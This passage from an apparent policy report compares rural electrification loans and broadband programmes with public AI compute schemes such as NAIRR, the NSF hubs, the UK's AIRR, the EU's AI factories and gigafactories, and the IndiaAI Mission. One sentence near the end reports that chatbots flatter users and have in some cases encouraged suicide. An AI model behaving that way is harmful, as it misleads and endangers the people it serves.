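The REA's loans worked well because power lines last for decades. Borrowing at 3 percent instead of 6 is worth about 27 percent of a 25-year loan. The same formula, with five years in place of 25, gives:

1 − A(6%, 5) / A(3%, 5) = 1 − 4.212 / 4.580 ≈ 8%

On a $1 million loan for power lines, the lower rate cuts the yearly payment from about $78,000 to $57,000. On a loan of the same size for chips that last five years, it cuts the payment from about $237,000 to $218,000. The saving is roughly $20,000 a year in both cases, but most of the payment on chips is principal, because the borrower has to repay the loan before the chips are obsolete.

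Six percent is a realistic private rate for a strong borrower. CoreWeave took out an $8.5 billion loan at less than 6 percent, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). A new cooperative would pay more. If its alternative was a loan at 10 percent, borrowing at 3 percent would be worth 17 percent of the amount borrowed on a five-year loan. If no bank would lend to it, public credit could decide whether it existed. But if the government had to charge 4 percent to cover its own borrowing, the subsidy would be only about 5 percent of the loan, compared with a private loan at 6 percent.

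CoreWeave's accounts suggest that 8 percent is the right order of magnitude. The company cut the average interest rate on its debt by almost three percentage points in a year, and says this saves it about $1.1 billion annually. That is about 11 percent of its annualized mid-2026 revenue. The share is a little above 8 percent, probably because the company also owes money on data centres still under construction.

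### How long chips last

All this assumes that chips last five years, but they usually keep working for longer. The operators of one research cluster replaced 0.36 percent of their A100s (released in 2020) and 0.82 percent of their H100s per year (Zeoli 2026, *How Long Does a GPU Last?*). Google's last P100s were still working when it retired them from its cloud in September 2026, nine years after the chip's release.

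Companies' accounts assume that servers last five or six years, but companies have adjusted that figure in opposite directions. In January 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five because AI technology was moving so quickly, according to the *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in its annual report. The same month, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years. Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* reports that this lowered Meta's depreciation charge for the year by $2.92 billion. By comparison, a critic of AI spending quoted in Fortune (2026) puts the life of steel mills and railway tracks at 40 to 45 years.

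A lender cares most about how long a chip stays profitable. In *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Mihir Kshirsagar argued that this period is well under five years. The rent for an H100 chip had fallen from over $8 an hour to about $2.10 by December 2025. Newer chips also do far more work per watt, and data centres are short of power, so he expected owners to scrap old chips before they wore out.

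So far, the evidence has gone against his argument. One-year H100 rents rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and in August CoreWeave said it had signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029. CoreWeave has good reason to advertise this contract, because, as Gerut (2026) reports in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*, investors worry about the chips that make up most of its $46.7 billion of property and equipment. The A100s in the contract may also be several years newer than the 2020 design. But current rents support CoreWeave's account, since Zeoli reports that A100s rent for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and cost about $0.40 an hour to run.

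Resale prices look much worse. Cao and colleagues found that the V100, released in 2018 at about $10,000, sold for $60 by March 2026, and that an A100 had fallen from $12,000 to $1,900. At Zeoli's rents, an A100 used 70 percent of the time would earn at least $3,800 a year after running costs, so it should sell for much more. It probably doesn't because few buyers of used chips have the servers, power, cooling and customers to put them to work. Cao and colleagues did put them to work, building a cluster of 128 used V100s and running it for a year. They estimate that it would now cost $22,000 to copy. The cluster can run a model with 70 billion parameters, but on an average electricity grid it emits over 40 times as much carbon per unit of output as new hardware, so old chips suit places with cheap, clean power.

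Rajgopal (2026) warns in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that an old chip that still works was not necessarily a good investment. That depends on what it earned in its early years. In Zeoli's model, an H100 bought in 2023 brings in half of its six-year cash in the first two years. Lenders seem to agree, since loans secured by GPUs usually last only three to five years.

The evidence favours five years as a prudent loan term and something like six to eight as a plausible working life while chips are scarce. Zeoli's figures show how much this matters. An H100 with its share of the server and network cost about $40,000 in 2023. It runs 6,132 hours a year, at a running cost of $0.40 an hour. If the owner repays the loan over the chip's working life, then:

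Cost per hour = 40,000 / (6,132 × A(r, n)) + 0.40

| Working life and loan term | Value of 3% credit, as a share of the loan | Cost per GPU-hour at 6% | Cost per GPU-hour at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5% | $2.84 | $2.71 |
| 5 years | 8.0% | $1.95 | $1.82 |
| 6 years | 9.2% | $1.73 | $1.60 |
| 8 years | 11.5% | $1.45 | $1.33 |

Even if a chip lasts eight years, cheap credit is worth less than half as much for chips as for power lines. It saves about 12 or 13 cents an hour at any lifetime in the table, while keeping the chip for eight years instead of five saves 50 cents. A cooperative would therefore gain more from finding good uses for old chips than from finding a cheap loan.

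Changes in the market price of compute can easily outweigh the benefit of a cheap loan. Suppose a cooperative had bought H100s in 2023 with a five-year loan at 3 percent and rented them to its members at cost, $1.82 an hour. Market rents that summer were more than four times as high. By October 2025, members could have rented the same chip elsewhere for $1.70, and some would have left, raising the cost for those who stayed. Five months later the market price was $2.35, and the cooperative would have been cheaper again. That 65-cent rise is about five times the benefit of the loan.

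Public credit would cut the cost of a data centre's long-lasting parts by a larger share than the cost of its chips. Zeoli puts the cost of space, cooling and a power connection at about $0.36 per GPU-hour. If that entire cost went to financing a building over 25 years, borrowing at 3 percent would save almost $0.10 per GPU-hour. The true saving would be smaller, since the $0.36 also covers staff and profit. A cheap loan for the building could therefore save nearly as much as one for the chips, although the chips cost about four times as much per hour.

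Private lenders are also much more willing to finance compute than they were to finance farm lines. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that a new data centre's revenues typically exceed its initial cost within a few quarters. A government that only made credit cheaper would add to the large amount of private money already available, most of which goes to the biggest customers.

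A cooperative that runs open-weight models would at least avoid one kind of obsolescence. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that AI models lose value because rivals release better ones. The company that paid to train a model bears that loss, while the cooperative can replace its models at no charge.

### When the model was carried to broadband

Congress extended the REA's lending to telephones in 1949. The share of farms with a telephone rose from 25 percent in 1940 to 65 percent in 1959, according to Ali's LPE Project article on broadband, *The Legacy of the Rural Electrification Act*. But much of the federal money for rural broadband went to large private carriers. In 2015 the ten largest telephone companies got more than $7 billion, spread over five years, in return for what Ali calls minimal obligations. Electric cooperatives could borrow from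 the Department of Agriculture, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) shut them out of its funds until 2018.

The FCC's Connect America Fund paid a single company to serve each area that had no service. Because this created monopolies, the fund required each company to offer download speeds of at least 10 megabits per second at a price close to what city customers paid. The price cap was about $89 a month in 2024.

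In *The Efficacy of the Connect America Fund in Addressing US Internet*, Manda, Srinivasavaradhan and colleagues (2024) checked 537,000 addresses in 15 states that four subsidized carriers had certified as served. They used software to look up each address on the carrier's website, as a customer would. Only 55 percent could get service, and only 33 percent could get it at the required speed. The check may be too harsh, because the rules count an address as served if the carrier could connect it within ten business days, even if the website shows no service. It also covered only four carriers, though three were among the biggest recipients. But a gap this wide is hard to explain by website errors.

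The conditions did help some of the people who got service. Manda and colleagues compared subsidised addresses with neighbours whom the same carrier served without subsidy or competition. The subsidised address had a better plan 27 percent of the time, and in those cases the typical speed was 75 percent higher. The main weakness was poor checking, since carriers reported their own progress and the fund's administrator accepted screenshots of a carrier's website as evidence.

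Many electric cooperatives have gone into broadband. About 60 had fibre projects in 2017, according to *Cooperatives Fiberize Rural America* (Trostle and Mitchell, 2017), and more than 240 had deployed broadband by 2025, according to NRTC's *REC Broadband Benchmarking Report 2025 Refresh* (2025). The cooperatives already owned poles, trucks and billing systems, and in many states they could run fibre along their existing easements. Members sometimes pushed their cooperative to offer broadband. The board of Delta-Montrose in Colorado was reluctant until members demanded the service. Co-Mo in Missouri applied several times for federal stimulus money without success, then paid for its network itself after members campaigned door to door.

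Jeong, Kaul and Luo (2020), in *Desert Places*, explain when a cooperative should do better than a company. A company improves its service until the cost of a further improvement equals what customers will pay for it. A cooperative's members also count benefits that nobody pays for, such as a local school or shop doing better, but its costs are usually higher because it is smaller and harder to manage. Suppose q is the quality of service that the company would choose. The cooperative will offer better service than the company if:

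unpaid local benefit of improving on q > the cooperative's extra cost of improving on q

They tested this with FCC data for 2014 to 2017 and found that cooperatives were more likely to offer internet service where companies' service was slow. The effect was stronger in rural places and in places with persistent poverty. When cooperatives entered these markets, they brought faster technology. But the providers reported those speeds to the FCC themselves, and Manda and colleagues found such self-reports unreliable when they came from large carriers.

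The rural model suited broadband well, but only some of the reasons apply to compute. Fibre, like a power line, lasts a long time, so a long, cheap loan is worth a lot. The cooperatives' poles and easements gave them an advantage in broadband that would not help them run GPUs, although their land and power connections might. In Jeong and colleagues' terms, compute could still bring large unpaid benefits, for instance if a better-equipped rural clinic keeps its patients healthier. But the clinic gets the same benefit from a server in another state, and a small cooperative's extra cost is probably higher in compute than in fibre, because economies of scale are so large.

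Tennessee and Georgia let electric cooperatives offer broadband but forbid them to pay for it with profits from electricity. This rule would carry over well to compute. Without a similar one, households could end up paying through their power bills for GPUs they never use.

### Five questions for any scheme

The records of electricity and broadband suggest five questions to ask of any plan for public or cooperative compute.

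1. Who is entitled to service? The Connect America Fund had a clear list of addresses and still failed many of them. A compute scheme needs an equally clear list of users, and it should specify how much compute they get, on what kind of chip, and for how long.

2. Who pays? REA borrowers paid nearly the full cost, and cheap credit made it affordable. Cheap credit covers much less of the cost of chips, so a scheme that wants prices well below the market's needs either a continuing subsidy from taxpayers or richer members who pay more than their share.

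3. Who funds replacement? Over the 25 years of one REA loan, a compute scheme might buy chips four or five times. To replace a $10 million cluster after five years at the same price, it would have to put aside about $1.9 million a year at 3 percent interest. A one-off grant leaves this out, and the service shrinks as the chips age.

4. Who controls the board, and who checks it from outside? Most electric cooperatives' members do not vote, and the TVA's customers cannot. Members of a compute scheme could leave more easily, but researchers with free allocations would have little reason to complain about how the board spends the money. The carriers' false certifications came to light because outsiders tested the service for themselves.

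5. Who is left out? The farms that waited longest for power were poor, remote or worked by sharecroppers. Jeong and colleagues found that cooperatives were more likely to respond to poor internet service in places with few immigrants and little ethnic diversity, which they take as signs of social cohesion. A compute scheme that relies on people to organise or apply will tend to miss those without contacts, time or technical staff, and its own usage figures will not count them.

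## How do national research clouds measure up to the electrification record?

In *A National Discovery Cloud*, the American computer scientists Foster, Lopresti and colleagues (2021) compared cloud computing, machine learning and simulation with the telegraph and electrification, and asked the federal government to give researchers and students a cloud of their own. They left open how to supply it. The government could fund public centres to buy and run machines, as it had done for supercomputers, or it could pay private cloud companies to serve researchers at little or no charge. Public centres would let scientists experiment with the hardware itself, which commercial clouds may have to forbid for security. Private clouds would be more efficient, because their owners had already invested billions. The options did not include lending users the money to buy their own machines, as the REA had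 done with power lines.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), mixes the two approaches by giving users time on both publicly funded machines and private ones that companies donate.

### The 2023 plan and its price

In January 2023 a task force that Congress had created published a plan for NAIRR, which it estimated would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and software, bought in three rounds of $750 million, two years apart. Each round's purchases would last six years, so replacing them as they wore out would cost an average of $375 million a year. The task force also wanted $55 million to $65 million a year for an organisation to run the service, and $5 million a year for outsiders to evaluate it.

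At $40,000 for each H100 and its share of the server and network, one round would have bought at most 19,000 chips, and all three rounds about 56,000. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates, was using the equivalent of 620,000 H100s at the end of 2025. The plan would have paid for a lot of ordinary research and teaching, but it would not have let universities train models that rival the leading ones.

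Spending on that scale needed approval from Congress. Members introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would have established NAIRR in law, in 2023, but it died when that Congress ended. Members reintroduced it in 2025. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* recounts that President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told the agency to start a pilot within 90 days. The pilot opened in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order a year later but kept the pilot, and his AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a "lean and sustainable" operation to run NAIRR.

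The REA also began under an executive order, but within a year Congress had given it a statute and authorised ten years of lending. A farmers' group that started organising in 1937 could expect the lender to still exist in 1940. NAIRR entered its third year with neither a statute nor a long-term budget. It depends on annual appropriations to NSF. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting these by more than half, but Congress refused. Kelley (2026) notes in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026.

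### What the pilot has to share out

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a guide for applicants, lists the machines at the federally supported centres, which have about 3,500 Nvidia GPUs between them. Roughly 1,360 are H100s or Grace Hoppers, which combine a chip of the same generation with an ordinary processor. The others are older and include 472 V100s, which now sell second-hand for as little as $60. Running all 3,500 around the clock for a year would provide about 30 million GPU-hours. NAIRR's users can have only part of that, because some of the machines also serve other federal programmes.

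More than 25 companies and non-profit organisations supply the rest, according to NSF. NSF says one of them, the cloud company Voltage Park, promised a million H100-hours. That is equivalent to running 114 chips for a year, and would have cost about $2.4 million at March 2026 rental prices. Others provide software or credits for using models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Companies that donate computing can stop. Dahan and colleagues listed three of the biggest private clouds, those of Nvidia, Amazon and Google, as "on pause" in January 2026, which left those of IBM, Microsoft and Voltage Park. GPUs were scarce at the time and rental prices were rising, so the companies may have preferred paying customers, or they may have already delivered what they had promised. A power company could not take back an REA line, because the cooperative owned it.

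Nobody has a standing duty to replace the public machines either. The task force's rolling purchases would have dealt with this. Without them, a centre that wants new chips generally has to win another grant.

### How a researcher applies

Researchers and teachers at eligible organisations in the United States can apply for any work with an AI component. Applicants describe the project in up to three pages. About one page covers the scientific goal, and another shows how they calculated the GPU-hours, storage or credits needed. The rest covers the team's experience and the support it will want.

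At least two reviewers read each proposal, in roughly monthly rounds. A committee then matches the successful proposals to machines, and may cut a request or move it to different hardware. Every organisation that supplies resources, including the private companies, has a representative on the committee. An applicant who wants only government-funded machines can ask to keep the proposal hidden from the companies. The decision comes within three months, and getting access to the machine takes another one to three weeks. The team then has 12 months to use its allocation and must make its results public.

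Dahan and colleagues give the example of a class of 150 students who each need half an A100 GPU for ten hours a week over two weeks to complete a final project. The class would use 1,500 A100-hours, which would cost roughly $1,500 to $2,400 at Zeoli's rental prices. For a class like this, the money probably matters less than having a working system and somebody to maintain it. Research requests can be far larger, and the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on them.

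The government can change which research it favours. In its first call for proposals, the NAIRR Pilot emphasised safe, secure and trustworthy AI. By 2026 it listed methods for scientific discovery first, although the same line still included interpretability, security and trust.

### More requests than machines

By spring 2025 the NAIRR Pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects, at most 58 percent of requests, though some were probably still under review. Its partners' resources were 80 percent in use.

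Requests vary enormously in size, so hours are a better measure of demand. *One Year In*, by OpenMined, a non-profit that gives the pilot privacy software, puts total requests at 100 million GPU-hours. OpenMined thinks this suggests that the compute is available and researchers mainly lack access to sensitive data. But the federal GPUs on the 2026 list would need more than three years to supply that many hours, even if they did nothing else. Private partners add to the supply, but it would take 100 gifts the size of Voltage Park's to cover the requests.

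The 100 million may also overstate demand. A farmer who wanted electricity in 1938 had to pay $5 to join and then a monthly bill, which gave the REA some measure of how much he wanted it. Researchers request free hours, and a careful applicant will ask for plenty, so the figure doesn't show how much they would buy at a given price.

By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, counts about 900 teams because she includes educators. The teams came from all 50 states, up from 42 in spring 2025.

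The geographical spread is good, but within each state the pilot mostly serves people who already do research. Many of its early users had funding from one of 11 federal agencies. Dahan and colleagues write that one of the common mistakes in proposals is failing to show that the team can work at the proposed scale, and a college that has never had GPUs will struggle to show this. The pilot has added a start-up allocation for such applicants, which requires an online form and at most one page of text. Reviewers answer within two weeks, and approved teams get one machine for up to three months.

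This makes it easier to begin, but a college still has to know that the NAIRR pilot exists, whereas the REA sent people to farmers' first meetings. A rural clinic that wants to run a model for its patients can't apply, because NAIRR supports only research and courses.

### An operations centre without a hardware budget

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center at UC San Diego to turn the pilot into a lasting service. The center and its partner, the Texas Advanced Computing Center at the University of Texas at Austin, will build a single national portal, coordinate the suppliers, train and support users, and set up a forum where users can say what they need.

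Bruch's list of duties does not include buying computers. GrantExec, a site for grant-seekers, says in its summary of the call, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, that the award cannot pay for infrastructure. The service will depend on the existing centres, private partners and a large computing facility that NSF is funding separately in Texas.

The award comes to $7 million a year, little more than a tenth of the roughly $60 million a year that the 2023 task force asked for to run NAIRR. The centre also has far less to run, because the $2.25 billion for computing, data and software was never provided.

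NSF remains in charge, and users can advise through the forum but have no votes. Neither NSF nor San Diego mentioned an outside evaluator when they announced the award, although the task force had budgeted for one. NAIRR publishes the names of its grant-holders and some details of each allocation. Who was turned down and how many granted hours went unused would be better measures of whether the service works, but that information is harder to find.

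The National Academies, which advise the government on science, studied NSF's computing as a whole in 2026. Their report, *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*, finds that the number of researchers who rely on NSF's computing and the cost of hardware are both rising faster than public investment. The committee advised NSF to form partnerships with other agencies and vendors, and to concentrate on what students and researchers need most but cannot get from their own institutions. For most universities, those needs would include large numbers of recent GPUs.

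### Hubs that must find their own machines

NSF's newest programme takes nearly the opposite approach. In the summer of 2026 NSF announced $100 million for up to ten state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, each a consortium of universities and colleges, preferably with state governments, companies and charities as partners. *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) sets the typical award at $4 million to $12 million per hub over five years and bars hubs from spending any of it on chips, storage or cloud time. The money pays for technical staff, training, teaching materials and coordination of the consortium.

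The consortium has to raise the money for the machines itself. When it applies, it must show that it has the resources or is acquiring them, and that they will be available for the full five years.

The REA did the opposite, lending the capital and leaving the organising to the members. Lack of capital had held farmers back, and a hub must find capital before NSF will help. The programme therefore suits states with a rich university, a willing legislature or a generous donor. Their neighbours can join a multi-state region, but a poor state without partners is likely to be left out. NSF will make only one award per state or region, and states that aren't ready can apply for planning grants.

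The work NSF does fund is still valuable. Facilitators who help a biologist get a model running do for compute roughly what the REA's demonstrations did for electric motors, and Frazier's proposed extension service would do much the same. Hubs must also explain how they will reach small institutions and community colleges, a reach that NAIRR's ordinary review does not guarantee.

Each consortium designs its own governing body and rules for sharing out computing time. NSF strongly encourages an external advisory board but does not require one. It also forbids applicants to budget their partners' contributions as formal cost sharing, which NSF could normally audit, so it may have little to enforce if a company withdraws its promised cloud credits in the third year. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell are among the companies that intend to support the hubs. All four sell the equipment that hubs will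 buy, so their support may also influence what the hubs choose.

The first proposals were due on November 4, 2026, and NSF plans to invite more every year.

California's own plan is further from having machines. SB 53, the AI safety law the state passed in 2025, calls for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud cluster to be set up within the University of California if possible. The consortium's 14 members would come from universities and national laboratories, labour unions, public-interest groups and the technology field. NAIRR reserves no seats for unions or consumer advocates, so CalCompute would give people other than its users more of a say.

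The law leaves the rest unsettled. The consortium must recommend who should have access and estimate the cost, including how to pay for it, in a report due by January 1, 2027. Even this work depends on a separate appropriation from the legislature. If the estimate covers only the first purchase of chips, CalCompute would have the same problem replacing them as NAIRR's centres.

### Britain, Europe and India

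Three large programmes abroad have gone further in supplying machines, by different means. All three require users to apply, and none gives anyone a right to service.

| | UK: AI Research Resource | EU: AI factories and gigafactories | India: IndiaAI Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply? | Researchers, companies and public bodies | Researchers and companies, especially start-ups | Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies |
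| Who pays? | The government | The EU and host countries; mostly private investors for gigafactories | Users, with up to 40 percent from the government |
| Who funds replacement? | The government, one budget at a time | Public budgets; private owners for gigafactories | The cloud companies that own the GPUs |
| Who controls and checks it? | The government and the universities that host the machines; consultants evaluate it | EuroHPC, which answers to the EU and member governments | The electronics ministry |
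| Who is left out? | People with a service to run but no research or development project | Anyone who needs a gigafactory now | Anyone who cannot pay the remaining share |

The UK bought its own machines. Its AI Research Resource, or AIRR, consists mainly of two supercomputers, Dawn at Cambridge and the much larger Isambard-AI at Bristol. UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) gives Isambard-AI 5,444 GPUs, which can produce nearly 48 million GPU-hours a year. That is more than all the federally supported GPUs on NAIRR's list, for a country with a fifth of the population. (The US has other big public machines, chiefly at the Department of Energy's laboratories, with their own application schemes.)

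A first-time user can have up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, according to a notice that Startup Networks reposted. That is enough to run four or five GPUs continuously. The UK government has offered science projects allocations of 200,000 and one million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI could serve at most 48 of the million-hour projects in a year, even if it did nothing else.

Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, describes the first official evaluation, in which the consultancy London Economics called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" for a government project. Researchers at 43 universities had run 414 projects, and about two-fifths of all users said access had led to a new innovation, product or service. A companion report estimates that Britain's public spending on AI compute returns six pounds for every pound spent.

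This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the REA. People who got free compute have reason to praise it, and a survey of them cannot show what they would have done without it. Kitchens and Fishback could compare counties that had borrowed different amounts. A similar test for AIRR would compare successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out.

Demand for the machines is now catching up with their capacity, which was sufficient in the period that London Economics studied. The government has since begun giving computing time to start-ups through Sovereign AI, a state-backed venture fund that also invests in them. Academics therefore compete for hours with companies in which the state may own a stake.

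Another consultancy, Technopolis, forecast future demand for the government, but its figures are hard to believe. Salmon reports an estimate that the UK already uses 33 billion to 40 billion H100-hours a year, of which national programmes supply about 15 percent. That would take about 4 million H100s running without a break, more than a quarter of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026. The national programmes' share would be about a hundred times what Isambard-AI can produce. Either the estimate or its units must be wrong, and the forecast of 1.1 trillion hours by 2031 starts from the same base. Technopolis's finding that references to AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities is unaffected because it comes from a separate count of publications.

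The UK has promised to expand its public AI compute twentyfold by 2030, with an extra £1 billion. The government also expects to have spent about £350 million on the Isambard-AI and Dawn supercomputers by then. Without new chips, machines fall behind quickly. In the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI slipped from 11th to 15th in the ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. The plans also depend on who is in office. Labour and its Conservative predecessors argued for a long time over whether anyone had set aside money for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh.

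Eight universities in northern England shared Bede, a smaller GPU system whose grant ran out in July 2026. Six of them agreed to pay for another year, according to the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026). Users from outside the group lost their allocation. Manchester's share rose from an eighth to a sixth, which the university presented to its researchers as good news. Bede's newest chips are oversubscribed, while its V100s are underused.

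The EU's programme has two tiers. The first consists of "AI factories", which are public supercomputers with staff to help start-ups, small companies and researchers use them. EuroHPC had chosen 19 sites for these by October 2025. The second tier, the gigafactories, would have around 100,000 advanced chips each, and private investors would pay most of the cost.

The EU's gigafactories are late. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, took delivery of its first chips. By December, Phillips-Robins and colleagues report, Abilene was running about 100,000 chips while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. In June 2026, more than a year after the EU announced the programme, nobody had begun construction. In November Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe planned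 seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026).

India's IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with about $1.25 billion over five years, signs up private cloud companies and subsidises the customers who rent their GPUs. By late 2025 it had about 38,000 GPUs on offer at an average of ₹65 an hour, or around 75 US cents. If the subsidy covered the full 40 percent of the price, the companies were receiving about $1.23 an hour. By Zeoli's figures, owning and running an H100 for five years with a loan at 6 percent costs about $1.95 an hour. Either the Indian average includes many cheaper chips, or the companies bid very low to win the work.

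The companies own the chips, so they bear the risk of obsolescence, which in the UK falls on the taxpayer. But if the subsidy ends, the arrangement will leave India with no machines of its own. It has also given a lot of compute to a few recipients. In 2025 the mission promised Sarvam, a start-up building a model for Indian languages, 4,096 H100s for six months. That is about 18 million GPU-hours, more than a third of what Isambard-AI can provide in a year.

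### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its life-cycle value. Doubling its electricity price would cost less, about $440 million. At full capacity the site would earn nearly $200 million a month, or about $2.4 billion a year. The delay costs much less than a year's sales because the site makes most of those sales later, and because chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so little money sits idle.

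A gigafactory with 100,000 chips would need about 200 megawatts, judging by Abilene. On the American figures, each year of delay would cost it about $1.1 billion. Seven of that size would lose nearly $8 billion a year, roughly a fifth of the planned €30 billion. This estimate is rough because European costs and prices differ, but it suggests that the Commission could lose more by being slow than it could save by negotiating hard over subsidies.

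A research cloud has no sales to lose, but its delays can be harder to make up. A company can serve its customers a year late, while a doctoral student gets nothing from a cluster that opens after graduation. Lewis and Severnini found that counties that got power ten or twenty years late were still behind in 2000. It is too early to know whether a few years without compute would set a university back in a similar way.

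Late buyers at least get better chips. A university that waits five years to buy GPUs gets several times the computing power from each one, whereas a farmer who waited five years for a line got much the same electricity. Delay therefore does the most harm after the purchase. If chips last five years, a cluster that waits a year for a power connection loses a fifth of its useful life, while a power line that will serve for decades loses very little.

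By this standard the UK did well, because Isambard-AI formally launched in July 2025 and was soon busy. The US took three years and eight months to get from the task force's plan to the award for the operations centre. The REA took about four and a half years to get from an executive order to 435,600 paying customers.

### Public money beside private money

The biggest American technology companies are spending $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about $76 million an hour. The $100 million that NSF will spend on the hubs over five years equals 78 minutes of that spending.

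Universities do not need to match the $670 billion, because most of it will serve paying customers or train commercial models. The money Congress committed to farm electricity is a fairer comparison. The 1936 Act authorised $410 million over ten years, when the American economy produced about $85 billion a year.

| Commitment | Average per year | Share of national GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Big technology companies' clusters, 2026 | $670 billion | 2% |
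| REA loans under the 1936 Act | $41 million | 0.05% |
| UK's extra £1 billion for AI compute | £200 million | 0.007% |
| NAIRR task force's plan, which Congress did not fund | $433 million | 0.001% |
| NSF's hubs | $20 million | 0.00006% |

The NAIRR and hub figures understate American public compute because they leave out what NSF and the Department of Energy spend on their own supercomputers. The REA's figure, in turn, counts loans, nearly all of which were repaid. The subsidy came from the low interest rate, which Kitchens and Fishback estimate was worth 18.9 percent of a typical loan. The equivalent subsidy in today's economy would be about $3 billion a year, seven times what the task force asked for and 150 times what the hubs will get.

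## Could users own compute together, or could every citizen be entitled to it?

A researcher with an allocation on a research cloud owns no part of the machines and may lose access to them next year. Some universities now buy computers together, and a few writers want cooperatives that would go further. Others want every citizen to have a right to some AI, regardless of who owns the machines.

### A cooperative of universities

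Schneider's proposed cooperative would belong to the universities that use it. They would pay for the service and elect the board, which would hire managers to run it at cost. The cooperative would run open-weight models rather than train large models itself, and it could send each question to the model that needs the least computing power to answer it well.

Each campus would choose its own models and write its own system prompts, which are standing instructions that shape a model's answers. A university could instruct a model to teach a method step by step instead of writing a student's essay. The members would also have to decide who can read the conversations. The cooperative could set up its servers so that even its own administrators cannot read them, or it could let universities audit them for cheating and misuse.

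Schneider estimates that the cost would be at or below what universities pay per user in recent deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, but AI tools generated his financial models and he cannot fully vouch for them. A rough calculation supports his estimate. At the end of 2025, OpenAI served around a billion people with about 870,000 H100-equivalents, or one for every 1,150 people. At that ratio, a cooperative with half a million students would need about 435 H100s. Renting them at the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour each would cost $9 million a year, or $18 per student.

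The real cost would be higher. Many of OpenAI's users ask only a few questions a week, students near a deadline all want the service at once, and the $18 doesn't include staff. An AI agent that works for hours on a student's code also needs much more compute than a chatbot. But even ten times as much compute would cost about $180 per student a year, so compute alone would probably not make the plan unaffordable.

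Renting first makes sense, because nobody knows in advance how much the members will use, and buying is a gamble on rental prices.

The cooperative would also take on liability for its models' answers. Chatbots get facts wrong, flatter their users and have in some cases encouraged suicide. A university that buys a chatbot can try to hold the seller responsible, but a cooperative running a free open-weight model has no seller to hold responsible. Schneider thinks several universities together could handle the liability better than one alone. He also considers paying an outside company to carry it, which he calls "merely a delegation of accountability," and allowing only approved uses, as ethics boards do for experiments. Requiring approval would rule out the casual use students are accustomed to.

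The REA's borrowers could promise a farmer that he risked only his $5 fee. If the cooperative were a separate non-profit corporation, it could usually make a similar promise to its member universities, but one large court judgment could still bankrupt the cooperative.

Students would be two steps away from the decisions, like households whose local electric cooperative part-owns a power producer. After readers raised this, Schneider added student board seats, which students would fill themselves. The closest parallel he knows is OCLC, a library cooperative, and he thinks its governance "leaves much to be desired."

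### What universities already share

Universities that pool their computing are often short of staff as well as chips. CASC, a coalition of more than 110 universities and computing centres, argues in *Regional Collaboration as Strategic Infrastructure* (2026) that few institutions can now keep up alone. It notes that a centre can catch up on a delayed hardware purchase, but people who leave when budgets are tight often do not come back. CASC's members would gain from the funding it asks for, but universities are acting on the same reasoning. The newest consortium has 15 southeastern members, according to the University of Kentucky's *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium* (2026).

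Three existing schemes share machines in different ways, and none works quite like the cooperative.

| | University cooperative (proposed) | Empire AI (New York) | CENIC AIR (California) | Schmidt Science Computing Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is entitled? | Students and staff of member universities | Researchers at member institutions | Members of a state education network | Researchers worldwide, with a share reserved for the host campus |
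| Who pays? | Members, through fees | The state, members and donors | Colleges, for their own machines | A philanthropy |
| Who funds replacement? | Members, if the fees allow for it | The state and members, one phase at a time | Each college | The donor at first, then probably the host |
| Who controls it? | A board that the universities elect, with student seats | A board of members and outsiders | Colleges own the machines; two central bodies run them | The host universities |
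| Who is left out? | Anyone outside a member university | Most small colleges | Clinics, firms and other outsiders | People with a service to run but no research project |

Empire AI is a non-profit corporation with its own bylaws, according to CNYBJ. SUNY, New York's public university system, says it has 10 member institutions and more than $500 million in public and private money. Members pay only part of the cost. For a 2025 expansion, the governor proposed $90 million of state money, alongside $50 million from new members and $25 million from SUNY over ten years, according to Rochester Beacon's *UR, RIT join artificial intelligence consortium* (2025).

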